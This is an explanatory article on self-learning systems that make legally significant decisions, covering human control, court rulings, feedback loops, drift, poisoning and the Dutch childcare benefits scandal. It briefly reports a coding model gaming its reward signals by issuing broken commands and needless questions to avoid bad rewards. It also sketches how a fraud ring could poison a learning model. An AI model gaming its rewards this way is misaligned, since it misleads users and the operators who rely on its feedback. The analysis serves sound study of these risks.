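# Self-learning systems that make legally significant decisions, and human control over them

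## What is a self-learning system, and which decisions are legally significant?

Public authorities and companies use software to decide, or to help decide, who receives a benefit, how much tax a person owes, who gets a loan and which travellers a border officer stops. Much of this software applies the same rules until somebody changes them. A self-learning system keeps changing its own decision rules in response to new data after its operator has put it into use. Some of these decisions are legally significant, meaning that they change a person's legal rights or duties, or affect the person to a similar degree. By law, the rules behind such decisions should usually stay the same long enough for people to read and challenge them. Courts and legislatures in Europe and elsewhere have responded to self-learning systems mostly by requiring some form of human control.

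### Four kinds of system

Automated systems differ in where their decision rules come from and in who can change those rules once the system is running. In the simplest kind, people write the rules, as in the French tax administration's program for calculating income tax. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French institution that defends users of public services, calls such programs, in which a person has thought out and written every instruction, closed algorithms. These programs can still go badly wrong. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) traces their typical failures to incorrectly coded rules or to software that distorted the policy behind it. But a person with access to the code can find the faulty rule.

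A frozen model learns its rules from data and does not change once it is in use. Developers collect past examples, and a learning procedure finds patterns that connect the features of each example with its outcome. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the spam filter as an illustration. People label e-mails as spam or not spam, and the filter learns patterns from these examples and uses them to sort new e-mails. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this batch learning, in which the developer analyses the data once, ships the result and takes in nothing new. Although nobody wrote the filter's rules, they stay fixed, so the same e-mail gets the same answer whenever it arrives.

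Conditions change, so an operator may train a new version of a system from time to time. If people test each new version and decide whether to release it, the system is a retrained model under human release. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes a cycle of training, deployment, monitoring and retraining, and gives the example of a Mexican system for targeting social services, whose interventions changed the households whose profiles it later processed. A model retrained under human release can become very different from the original over time, but people approve each version before its release.

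Finally, a system can change itself in use. In the summer of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Eva estimated how common infection was in each group of travellers, picked some of them to test, and revised its estimates as results came in. *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, reports that Eva covered all 40 ports of entry and found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*, a notice from the operations research society INFORMS, adds that Eva ran continuously from 6 August to 30 October and processed travellers from more than 40,000 households a day.

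A system is self-learning, rather than retrained, if its updates take effect without anyone's approval, however often they occur. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) splits a learning system into a part that updates the model and a part that uses the model to decide, and notes that updates may run continuously, at fixed intervals or in response to a trigger. A system that rewrites its own rules only once a week can therefore be self-learning. If a person releases every version, the system is not self-learning, even if it changes daily. *Position* (2026) makes the same distinction when it contrasts periodic retraining with a learner that updates its policy "without human intervention", and it recommends the latter for deployed systems.

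A system with a frozen component can still change. *Jev-DLC* (2026) describes a design in which the model that scores the candidate choices never changes, but a stored state changes whenever a user accepts or revokes a decision. That state is meant to alter later decisions. An auditor who checked only the model would find it identical every month and could miss that the system's decision rules had changed.

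### Two senses of "self-learning"

Lawyers and judges use "self-learning" in a narrow sense, for systems that change themselves during use, and in a broad sense, for any machine learning, including models that stay fixed after training. The European Commission uses the narrow sense. The EU's AI Act includes "adaptiveness after deployment" as an optional element in its definition of an AI system. The Commission's guidelines explain this as a self-learning capability that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input may later produce a different result.

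Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2023) used the broad sense when it ruled on police data analysis in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. It equated self-learning systems with artificial intelligence in general and contrasted them with deterministic systems, whose functions programmers have rigidly fixed. A frozen model fits neither description well, because it does not evolve in use but nobody fixed its rules by hand. The court held that a statute allowing police to run such analyses as a precaution, before any identifiable danger exists, must explicitly rule out self-learning systems. On the broad reading, that excludes frozen models too. Hesse was not using AI at the time, but as bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* explains, the wording of its statute would have permitted it, and the judges set their standards accordingly.

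In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice addressed self-learning systems in a case about airline passenger data. EU law lets national police units screen passengers against "pre-determined criteria", and the court held that this requirement precludes AI in "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can modify the assessment process "without human intervention or review". Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), calls the passage rather ambiguous. The words in brackets suggest that the court meant all machine learning. The clause about human intervention suggests that it meant only systems that change themselves, since the clause would otherwise be redundant. But the court may have believed that all machine learning modifies itself, and included the clause simply as a description. A border police unit using a model that stays fixed after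 training would therefore break the law on the first reading but not on the second. A unit whose staff review every retrained version before release has a good but not certain argument that it complies on either reading.

Parties to a case sometimes disagree about how a system works as well as whether to call it self-learning. The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that linked files from many public bodies, to look for benefit and tax fraud. Before The Hague District Court (2020), the claimants described it as deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and data mining. The State replied that it compared existing files using a simple decision tree, and a minister had told parliament that it was not self-learning. The court could not check, because the State had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators. It assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the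 time, but noted that the legislation left room for deep learning and allowed officials to adjust the risk model after an evaluation. It therefore found the system "in line with" self-learning ones. This conclusion conflates a system that officials adjust with one that changes itself. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, objected to the term "self-learning" itself, which it thought misleading because an algorithm does not know or understand reality.

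We use "self-learning system" in the narrow sense of a system that changes itself in use. This sense is the useful one for questions of control because it distinguishes these systems from frozen models. Where a court or an author uses the term for any machine learning, we say so.

### Which decisions count

The working definition of a legally significant decision follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Legal effects are usually easy to identify. For example, refusing a housing benefit denies a claim against the state, and a tax assessment creates a debt.

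Similar effects take more judgement to identify. The Hague District Court relied on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, under which the relevant factors are whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and, at the extreme, whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. A refused loan can meet this test even though nobody has a right to a loan. A less obvious example is the score that the Austrian employment agency AMS developed in 2019 for the job prospects of unemployed people. According to the Defender of Rights, the score sorted them into three groups. People in the lowest group would receive less help from the agency, and their chances of finding work may well depend on that help, even if their legal rights stay the same. At borders, the effect can be brief but immediate.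 A traveller whom Eva selected had to self-isolate for a day or two while a laboratory processed the sample.

### Systems that decide, recommend or select

Systems differ in how directly they determine the outcome. The French income-tax program decides the assessment itself, and no official takes part in the individual case. Other systems only recommend. According to the Defender of Rights, when a French local authority sets the amount of a disability benefit, the algorithm's result is one of several elements that lead to the decision. Other systems select people for investigation. French family-benefit funds, for example, use risk scores to target checks for error and fraud.

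These labels describe how a system is designed, but it may be used differently in practice. A German credit agency calculated scores that banks used to assess loan applications. Formally, the agency only supplied information and the bank decided. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself a decision if it plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. Otherwise the rules on automated decisions would bind neither firm, since the agency would say that it had decided nothing. How much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer "solely automated" is a separate legal question.

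Selecting someone for investigation can significantly affect them, even if the investigation finds nothing. The Hague District Court concluded that a SyRI risk report significantly affected the person it named, even though a report did not always lead to an investigation and could not be the only ground for a penalty. The authorities could keep the report for two years and tell the police and prosecutors about it on request. The court did not rule on whether the reports were automated decisions within the exact meaning of the GDPR, so it left open which legal protections apply to such a selection.

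### Two levels of human control

Human control can apply to a single case or to the whole system. The Defender of Rights calls these "individual" and "system" controls. In case-level review, a person examines one decision before or after it takes effect. In system-level control, people set, test, approve, monitor, stop or reverse the rules as a whole. Much of this system-level work happens before anyone applies. With a learning system, people first choose the objective, the training data and the measures of error, and later monitor the system's performance and audit it.

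Engineers and lawyers also speak of humans "in", "on" and "over" the loop, often loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the first two precisely. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can intervene to stop or change it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. For example, an official is in the loop if a program waits for their approval before sending a refusal, and on the loop if the program sends the refusal after an hour unless they object. The screens may look almost the same, but if the official is away, only the second program sends the refusal.

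A person over the loop works on the process rather than on individual cases, for instance by setting limits in advance or by auditing a month of decisions and correcting the rules for the next. Baum and Laux don't use this third term and treat such work as a form of being on the loop, "anticipatory" when people set the limits beforehand and "asynchronous" when they review afterwards. The separate term is useful because over-the-loop work is system-level control, while a person in the loop normally performs case-level review. A person on the loop may do either, by halting one refusal or by shutting down the whole system. Appeals fit these terms poorly because an official who reverses a refusal on appeal reviews a single case, but only after the decision has taken effect.

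None of the terms indicates whether the control is any good. An official who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it is in the loop, but on Baum and Laux's account provides no oversight. They also point out that a person's role depends on which process one is considering. This matters for self-learning systems because one process produces decisions and another updates the system. An official may have to approve every refusal while the rules behind the refusals change each week without anyone's approval.

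### A housing-benefit authority

A hypothetical authority that decides 200,000 housing benefit applications a year illustrates these distinctions. A model scores each application by how likely the applicant is to be ineligible, and the system refuses the 20,000 applications (10%) with the highest scores. Of these refusals, 5% are wrong, so 1,000 households a year do not get a benefit they are entitled to. These wrong refusals are only 0.5% of all applications, and the authority could quote that figure to make the system look more accurate. The example does not specify how many of the 180,000 approvals are wrong.

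Every week the model updates itself from recorded outcomes, and the new version replaces the old one without anyone's approval. If applications arrive evenly, each version handles about 3,850 and refuses about 385, about 19 of them wrongly. The 5% share of refusals that are wrong is an average over the year, and any single update could raise or lower the rate.

The authority therefore runs a self-learning system that makes legally significant decisions with nobody in the loop. Small design changes would alter that description. If an official had to sign each refusal, there would be a person in the loop for the 385 weekly refusals but still none for the update. If the system only flagged applications for a closer look, it would select applications rather than decide them. If a committee had to test and approve each weekly version before it went into use, the authority would have a frequently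 retrained model rather than a self-learning system.

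## How does learning after deployment change a system's decisions?

After the housing-benefit authority's system has scored and decided a week's applications, officials record what they find out about some of the applicants. A learning procedure then adjusts the model so that its scores fit these outcomes slightly better. This adjustment changes the rule for refusing people, although nobody has chosen a new one.

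### One learning step

Suppose the model is a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of an applicant's features into a score between 0 and 1. If x stands for the features and w for the weights, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

The recorded outcome, y, is 1 if the applicant turned out to be ineligible and 0 if not. Once outcomes have come in, the procedure replaces the weights:

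w(new) = w(old) − η × average of (p − y)·x

The average in this formula is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Larger models, including language models, learn by variants of the same update, with a different measure of error and far more weights.

In a simple example with three weights, every applicant starts from −1.0, an irregular income adds 0.8, and a move within the past year adds 0.5. An applicant with both features has a sum of 0.3 and a score of 0.57. The cut-off is 0.60, so the system approves her application. That week, officials discover that another person, who has an irregular income but has not moved, was not entitled to the benefit. The model had given that person a score of 0.45, so p − y is −0.55. With a learning rate of 0.2,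 the update adds 0.11 to both the starting value and the weight on irregular income. If the first applicant had submitted the same application a week later, her sum would have been 0.52 and her score 0.63, and the system would have refused her under the same cut-off.

Neither her circumstances nor the law changed between the two weeks, and no official decided that irregular income should count for more. The example exaggerates the influence of one case, because a real update averages over many outcomes. A single discovery would barely move the weights, but a week with unusually many could move them this far.

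The procedure fits the weights to whatever the operator records, which may not be what the operator wants. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding assistant, retrains its Composer model on the behaviour of its users. It converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their sessions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and puts it into use in about five hours. Daily Dose of DS explains that the rewards reflect signals such as whether a user kept a suggested edit. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits as a result, but the model also learned to issue broken commands and ask needless questions because this helped it avoid bad rewards. Similarly, if a benefit authority recorded every refusal without an appeal as correct, the updates would favour refusing people who are unlikely to appeal.

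### Outcomes that nobody records

An authority that refuses an application often never finds out whether the refusal was right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem wherever decisions screen people in or out, which includes most decisions about benefits, loans and jobs.

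The housing-benefit authority wrongly refuses 1,000 households a year. If a fifth of them appeal and win, 200 of these mistakes enter the records, and the authority's error rate among refusals appears to be 1% instead of 5%. In a typical week, about four of the 19 wrongful refusals reach the update as mistakes. The other 15 either leave no outcome or, if the authority treats silence as confirmation, count as correct decisions. Testing the system on the same records would not reveal the problem. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

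Wrongful approvals are easier to find than wrongful refusals, because the authority can check people who receive the benefit. The records therefore contain many more wrongful approvals, and the updates make the system stricter. Other checking practices have the opposite effect. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-checking system in which analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. They find the false alarms but not most of the cases the system wrongly cleared, so updates based on the errors they find would make the system too lax. Whether the rules become stricter or more lenient depends partly on which decisions the staff check.

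More data of the same kind does not necessarily improve a model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far as possible from the one that complete records would produce. Their proof uses two types of applicant, one nine times as common as the other, all of whom have a good outcome. In lending, this would mean that every applicant would repay. A lender that begins by accepting only the rarer type observes repayments only from that type. Because a single weight determines both types' scores, retraining raises the rarer type's score and lowers the common type's still further. With complete records, one retraining would lead the lender to accept everybody. A model with a separate weight for each type would avoid this error, but it would still have no evidence about the people the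 lender refuses.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst plausible outcomes for refused applicants, within a range that the lender must supply. They prove that this limits the damage from any single retraining, and that the limit is tighter if the lender refuses fewer people or can narrow the range. In their simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as training on complete records. But a lender that knows nothing about the people it refuses has to supply the full range from 0% to 100%, which makes the guarantee weak.

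Collecting the missing outcomes is more direct. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that always investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In their simulations, this practice could prevent the model from ever learning the true pattern. The model could learn it when claims were chosen at random, with a higher chance of selection for those more likely to be fraudulent, although the general conditions under which this works are still a conjecture. This method requires investigators to spend some of their time on claims that look innocent.

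The housing-benefit authority could have officials investigate 40 randomly chosen refusals a week. They would find about two wrongful ones, too few to judge any single weekly update. Over a year, the 2,080 checks would measure the average error rate to within about one percentage point.

### Runaway feedback

Missing outcomes do more harm when the system also decides where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police patrols, but its mathematics applies equally to benefit inspections. In a benefits version of the model, an inspector visits one of two districts, A or B, each day. An urn holds a red ball for every benefit error found in A and a black ball for every one found in B. Each morning the inspector draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the visit uncovers another error, the inspector adds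 a ball of the same colour.

Let n(A) and n(B) be the numbers of balls, and λ(A) and λ(B) the chances that a visit uncovers an error. The probability that the next find comes from A is

n(A)λ(A) / [n(A)λ(A) + n(B)λ(B)]

If the two districts have the same error rate, λ cancels out and leaves only A's share of past finds. On average, new finds are then divided between the districts in the same proportion as past finds, whatever produced that proportion. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution (a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1) whose shape depends only on the balls in the urn at the start.

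If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, including 90 to 10. If it starts with three finds in A and one in B, A has a seven in eight chance of permanently receiving more than half of the visits. A longer history does not solve this. If the urn starts with 300 finds in A and 100 in B, A's share will almost certainly stay close to 75%, even though the districts are identical. If the inspector tossed a fair coin each morning to choose a district, the records would eventually show that the rates are equal.

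When the error rates differ, the urn model is certain to send a share of visits approaching 100% to the district with the higher rate, because each extra find there leads to more visits, and those visits are more likely to produce another find. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get only about 52% of the visits for inspections to match errors. The shift can be very slow, however. At these rates, the equations imply that, from an equal start, A's finds would have to multiply more than a billionfold before B received 90% of the visits. If B's rate were double A's, a ninefold increase would be enough. When the rates are nearly equal, the luck of the early finds is the more practical worry.

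Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and let old records gradually disappear from the urn. Within 1,000 simulated days, the district that should have received 56.7% of the patrols received all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the police go, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Their correction is to discard finds in proportion to visits. Suppose the inspector spends 90 of 100 days in A and 10 in B, and each visit has a 10% chance of a find. The inspector will make nine finds in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of the finds in A and 10% of those in B leaves an average of 0.9 in each, which correctly shows that the rates are equal. Alternatively, the authority can keep every find and divide the number in each place by the probability of a visit there. Nine divided by 0.9 and one divided by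 0.1 both give ten. With this correction, the simulated patrols approached the right shares.

The correction assumes that a visit uncovers errors at the true rate, so it would not help if inspectors searched harder in one district than in the other. The authority must also know how likely each visit was. Reweighting cannot make up for the lack of data on applicants who had no chance of a visit, such as those below a fixed cut-off for inspection. This kind of correction therefore needs some random selection, like that of Revelas and colleagues.

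Feedback can also change who applies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of products that work badly for non-native speakers. These users leave, the data include fewer of them, and the next version serves them even worse. Similarly, households that expect a refusal may stop applying for housing benefit, and an authority that studied only its applicants would overlook them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to address feedback loops.

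### When people respond to the model

In the urn model, inspections change the records but not the districts. Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and ask what happens if the operator keeps retraining the model.

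They write θ for the model's weights and D(θ) for the population of cases and outcomes that results from using the model. A loss function, ℓ, measures the error on a case Z. Each retraining chooses the weights that would have done best on the population produced by the previous version:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over Z drawn from D(θ(t))

The population then responds to the new version, so this model may already be out of date when it comes into use.

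Repeated retraining settles on a final model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the population shifts when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, and β measures how strongly changes in the data or the weights can alter the gradient. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

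In a simple example from Perdomo and colleagues, an authority predicts the rate of false claims in a district and inspects heavily whenever the prediction is at least one half. Heavy inspections stop all false claims, but without inspections everybody makes them. If the system predicts a low rate, the authority doesn't inspect and the rate rises to 100%, so the next version predicts 100%. The authority then inspects, the rate falls to zero, and the following version predicts zero. Each version fits the latest data perfectly but becomes wrong as soon as the authority acts on its prediction.

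When retraining does settle, it reaches a performatively stable point, where the model is the best one for the population that it helped to create. Retraining on fresh data would give the same model again. A different model could still predict better once the population had responded to it. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a natural bias of 0.2 and a response of 0.2 to each unit of the model's weight, repeated retraining moves the weight from 0.2 to 0.24, then 0.248, and finally to 0.25. But the weight with the lowest error is 0.33 when the coin's response is included. The stable model and the best model are close together if the population responds only weakly, and they prove a limit on the distance between the two.

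Lower error would not necessarily benefit the people concerned. The weight of 0.33 lowers the error by making the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a bank whose interest rates cause the defaults it predicts can have an accurate, stable model, and it will never learn from retraining that lower rates would have prevented some of those defaults. The stability of a model's predictions does not establish that the decisions based on them are lawful or fair.

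The theory also assumes that the operator observes outcomes for the whole population. Valdrighi and colleagues show that convergence is not guaranteed without this assumption. The housing-benefit authority observes few outcomes among the people it refuses, so it could not rely on that guarantee even if applicants reacted only mildly to its model.

### Why a frozen model also goes wrong

A model that is trained once and then left alone can still lose accuracy through drift, a change over time in the cases or in how their features relate to the right outcome. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a model that predicted which questions would attract interest on online forums. Accuracy was measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so a score of 0.5 is as good as guessing. Over 52 weeks without retraining,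 the AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Retraining every quarter largely restored it.

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) trained a credit risk model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on loans from the next nine years. Its average AUC was 0.608, compared with 0.661 for a model retrained every year. A policy of retraining only when the data had shifted markedly, which happened once, reached 0.641. This result may overstate how well the policy would have worked in practice, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same years on which they tested it. The comparison also leaves out applicants whom lenders refused, because the data include only loans that were granted.

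Updating also reduces costs in industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compares ways of updating models that predict maintenance needs, using five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations. Methods designed to learn new configurations without losing the old ones reduced cost indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. In fraud detection, where offenders adapt, operators have automated the decision to retrain. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce system that starts retraining whenever its performance over seven days drops by 5%.

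If parliament raises the income limit for housing benefit, a frozen model will keep giving high scores to people who have just become eligible. A learning model will adapt, but slowly. If it trains on the past year's outcomes, then four weeks after the change, 48 of its 52 weeks of data still date from before it. The authority knows the new limit and the date it takes effect, so it should write the limit into the system directly. Learning is more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a shift in the rental market.

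The evidence for updating is strong, but it does not show that updates should take effect without approval. The forum and loan studies compare frozen models with models retrained every quarter or year, which is slow enough for people to test each version before releasing it. Self-learning has a clearer advantage when conditions change faster than people can review new versions, as they might at the border during an epidemic but rarely do in housing benefit.

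### Forgetting, poisoning and churn

An update that improves a model on recent cases can make it worse on others. A neural network uses the same weights for many kinds of case, so training on new cases may overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. At the housing-benefit authority, most students might apply in September. By the following August, the model would have been updated for almost a year on data with hardly any students in it, and its accuracy for them could have fallen just before they apply again.

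Language models forget too. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports experiments in which models lost reasoning ability and general knowledge as developers trained them on one task after another. Among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. In another experiment, such training also eroded the models' safety behaviour. Some of the loss was recoverable, however, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped using it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) likewise reports that a model could fail to produce a fact while still showing traces of having learned it.

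According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), the most reliable protection currently available is to give the model access to old data during new training. The authority would need to include data on last September's students in every weekly update. This would not address wrongful refusals missing from the old data, and after a change in the law it would preserve outcomes that are no longer correct.

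Learning in use also gives outsiders a way to change the rules. In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately feeds misleading cases into the training data. A fraud ring could submit many genuine applications that share a feature, such as the same letting agent, then submit false ones once the model treats that agent as a sign of eligibility. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term adversarial feedback loop for the broader case in which people react to a model's decisions and so influence its later training. An applicant who rearranges their papers to get a better score may at first affect only their own case, but will also affect later applicants if the authority trains on the result. A self-learning system remains exposed to poisoning for as long as it learns, whereas a frozen model is exposed only until its training ends.

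Individual decisions can flip even when nobody interferes and the average stays the same. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines churn as the share of cases on which two successive versions disagree. When one version is right in 90% of cases and the next in 91%, churn may be as low as 1% if the new version only corrects mistakes, or as high as 19% if it corrects all of the old mistakes (10% of cases) and makes new ones in another 9%.

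The housing-benefit authority refuses about 385 of 3,850 applications in a week. Suppose next week's version, given the same applications, would approve 40 of those 385 people and refuse 40 others. If each group of 40 contains two eligible households, the number of refusals and the error rate stay the same, although 80 people would receive a different decision. A monthly report on average performance would not show these changes. Updates can also disrupt the work of people who use the scores because, as Rahman and Tabassum note, sudden changes may invalidate rules of thumb based on the old version.

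Some of these flips are predictable. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trains a second model on a resampled version of the same data and looks for cases where the two models give different predictions. On chemistry data, these differences were a better guide to which predictions were most likely to flip after retraining than the first model's own uncertainty. A similar test on benefit applications could identify applicants whose result depends largely on which past cases happened to be in the training data.

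### Systems that change outside their weights

The weekly update changes a model's weights. Systems built on language models can also change in other ways, and Hou and colleagues argue that research on continual learning has shifted to reflect this. Researchers used to assume that a model learned during training, before it was used, and stored what it learned in its weights. Developers now also build systems that learn while in use and store what they learn outside the model, in memories, reusable procedures and written instructions.

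Some of this learning still alters weights. Hou and colleagues describe a method that gives a model several attempts at each new question, treats the majority answer as correct and trains the model to produce it more often. Such a system needs no recorded outcomes, so training would reinforce any mistake it makes consistently. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a large model that edits its own weights directly. Both are research methods, and neither paper presents its method as ready for decisions about benefits.

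Stored memory is a simpler way for a system to learn after deployment. Suppose the authority uses a language model to draft decisions, and an official corrects a draft with the comment that seasonal workers must submit twelve payslips. If the system saves that comment and retrieves it in later cases, it has acquired a new rule, perhaps an unlawful one, even though its weights stay the same, as in the Jev-DLC design.

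Memory is easier to control than weights because people can read it and, as *RADE* (2026) points out, correct or delete an item without retraining the model. Removing one case's influence from the weights is much harder. But *RADE* also warns that a memory without a policy on what it keeps amounts to "uncontrolled persistence". Systems also shorten their memories to save space, and Hou and colleagues note that a summary can silently undo an earlier improvement if it omits the reason for the change. In the authority's case, a summary might keep the rule about twelve payslips but drop a later note that the rule applied only to one scheme.

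Changes to a system's instructions or the documents it retrieves can also change its decisions. If the system looks up the authority's handbook before drafting a decision, anyone who edits the handbook can change the outcome. This is useful when the law changes, because a new page can take effect the same day, but a clerk who tidies up a paragraph may alter thousands of decisions without realising it. The credit-checking system in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* limits this risk by keeping the language model fixed, allowing only small, named changes to its rules, and testing each change on a separate set of cases before adopting it.

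Finally, the authority may not control the model. Many organisations rent a language model from a vendor, which releases new versions of it. This is not self-learning, because people at the vendor release each version, but the model can change without anyone at the authority approving it. A version that performs better on general tests may still treat housing applications differently, for instance by reading an ambiguous tenancy agreement more strictly. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, advise organisations to test models against their own work and to take their dependence on providers into account. For the authority, that would mean keeping a fixed set of past applications and running them through every new version. It can test a version before using it only if the vendor announces the change and lets customers stay on the old version until they have finished testing.

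## Where have automated systems decided about people's rights, and what went wrong?

Public authorities have been automating decisions about people's rights for decades, but no one seems to have published a count of the systems that keep learning while in use. The best-known failures involved a Dutch model that officials repeatedly retrained, and Australian and South African systems that applied fixed rules.

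### How common is continued learning?

Inventories of public algorithms tend to sort systems by purpose. According to the Defender of Rights, Etalab, the French government's data department, lists four uses: calculating entitlements from predefined rules, matching supply with demand, predicting risks, and helping users make choices. Only the first category indicates where the rules come from. A model that predicts which businesses will default, one of Etalab's examples, could be frozen, retrained once a year or updated every night. The *Report on auditing discrimination and bias within Estonian public sector ADM systems* (2026) maps the risks of bias and how agencies assess them, which is also separate from how the systems change.

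The lists are also incomplete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies about their AI and found 433 systems, only 5% of which appeared in the national algorithm register. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports (2023) contacted dozens of cities about the algorithms they used on welfare recipients. Only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, and it handed over the trained model only when it faced possible court action. Complaints add little information. The Defender of Rights receives few about algorithms, because people object to the outcome of a decision and cannot see the process behind it.

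The known examples still suggest that authorities mostly use human-written rules where the law fixes an amount or a procedure in detail, as in French income tax or Parcoursup, the French university admissions portal. They also suggest that authorities use machine learning more often to decide whom to check or help, as with Rotterdam's system and the Dutch childcare model, which its operators retrained for years. The clearest example of a self-learning system is Eva, which selected travellers for testing at the Greek border. Some authorities rule such systems out, as Finnish agencies do for automated decisions. Self-learning systems that decide about legal rights therefore appear to be rare, but the records are too poor to be sure. Private firms publish even less, though their automated decisions can also be serious, as when Uber deactivates a driver's account.

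A system can cause harm even if it doesn't learn while in use. Critics of AMS, the Austrian jobseeker score, objected to its weights. According to the Defender of Rights, the score counted against women, people with disabilities and people over 30, and it penalised women with children but not men with children. The Austrian data protection authority declared the system illegal. An appeal reversed that decision, but the agency stopped using the score after the controversy.

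In Denmark, a model known as "Model Abroad" uses nationality to look for people who have moved away while still receiving benefits. According to Fortune (2024), Amnesty International found that 90% of the cases opened because of this model were not fraud. The model could still be better than random checks. If only one recipient in a hundred had moved abroad, for example, a model that was right in one case out of ten would be right ten times as often as random checks. But nine in ten of the people investigated because of the model had done nothing wrong, and it had selected them partly by nationality.

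### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state reimburses between a third and 96% of parents' childcare costs, depending on their income. It pays in advance and works out the entitlement later, so parents may have to pay money back. From 2011 the tax authority's benefits office focused increasingly on fraud, and the pressure to do so grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

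In April 2013 the office began using a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check before payment. The Dutch finance ministry described the model to parliament in a letter of November 2021, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*. Every month the model gave each new application or requested change a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked those with the highest scores, and the number they checked depended on how many staff were available.

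The model used several dozen indicators, including the applicant's income, benefit debts, number of children, whether they had a partner, and the distance between their home and the childcare provider. Another was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Employees had proposed this because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned it in 2013, the year the model came into use, and concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could have a discriminatory effect.

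#### Was the model self-learning?

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which made the model widely known outside the Netherlands, calls it a self-learning algorithm. Amnesty defines such algorithms as able to learn from experience and change how they work "without these changes being explicitly programmed by humans". That definition also covers models that people retrain by hand, since nobody programs the weights of a model that learns from data. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) used the same term in its investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

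The details point to a retrained model. Staff regularly added examples of correct and incorrect applications, and the model then recalculated the weights and cut-off values. Data analysts chose which indicators to offer it and withdrew those that had stopped being useful. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight scorecards, which list the indicators with their points. They are dated between March 2016 and April 2019, three to nine months apart. However, in a second letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (December 2021), the Ministerie van Financiën explained that the values could differ from month to month. The ministry did not mention in either letter whether anyone had to approve a new version before use. If nobody had to, the model was partly self-learning even in the narrow sense.

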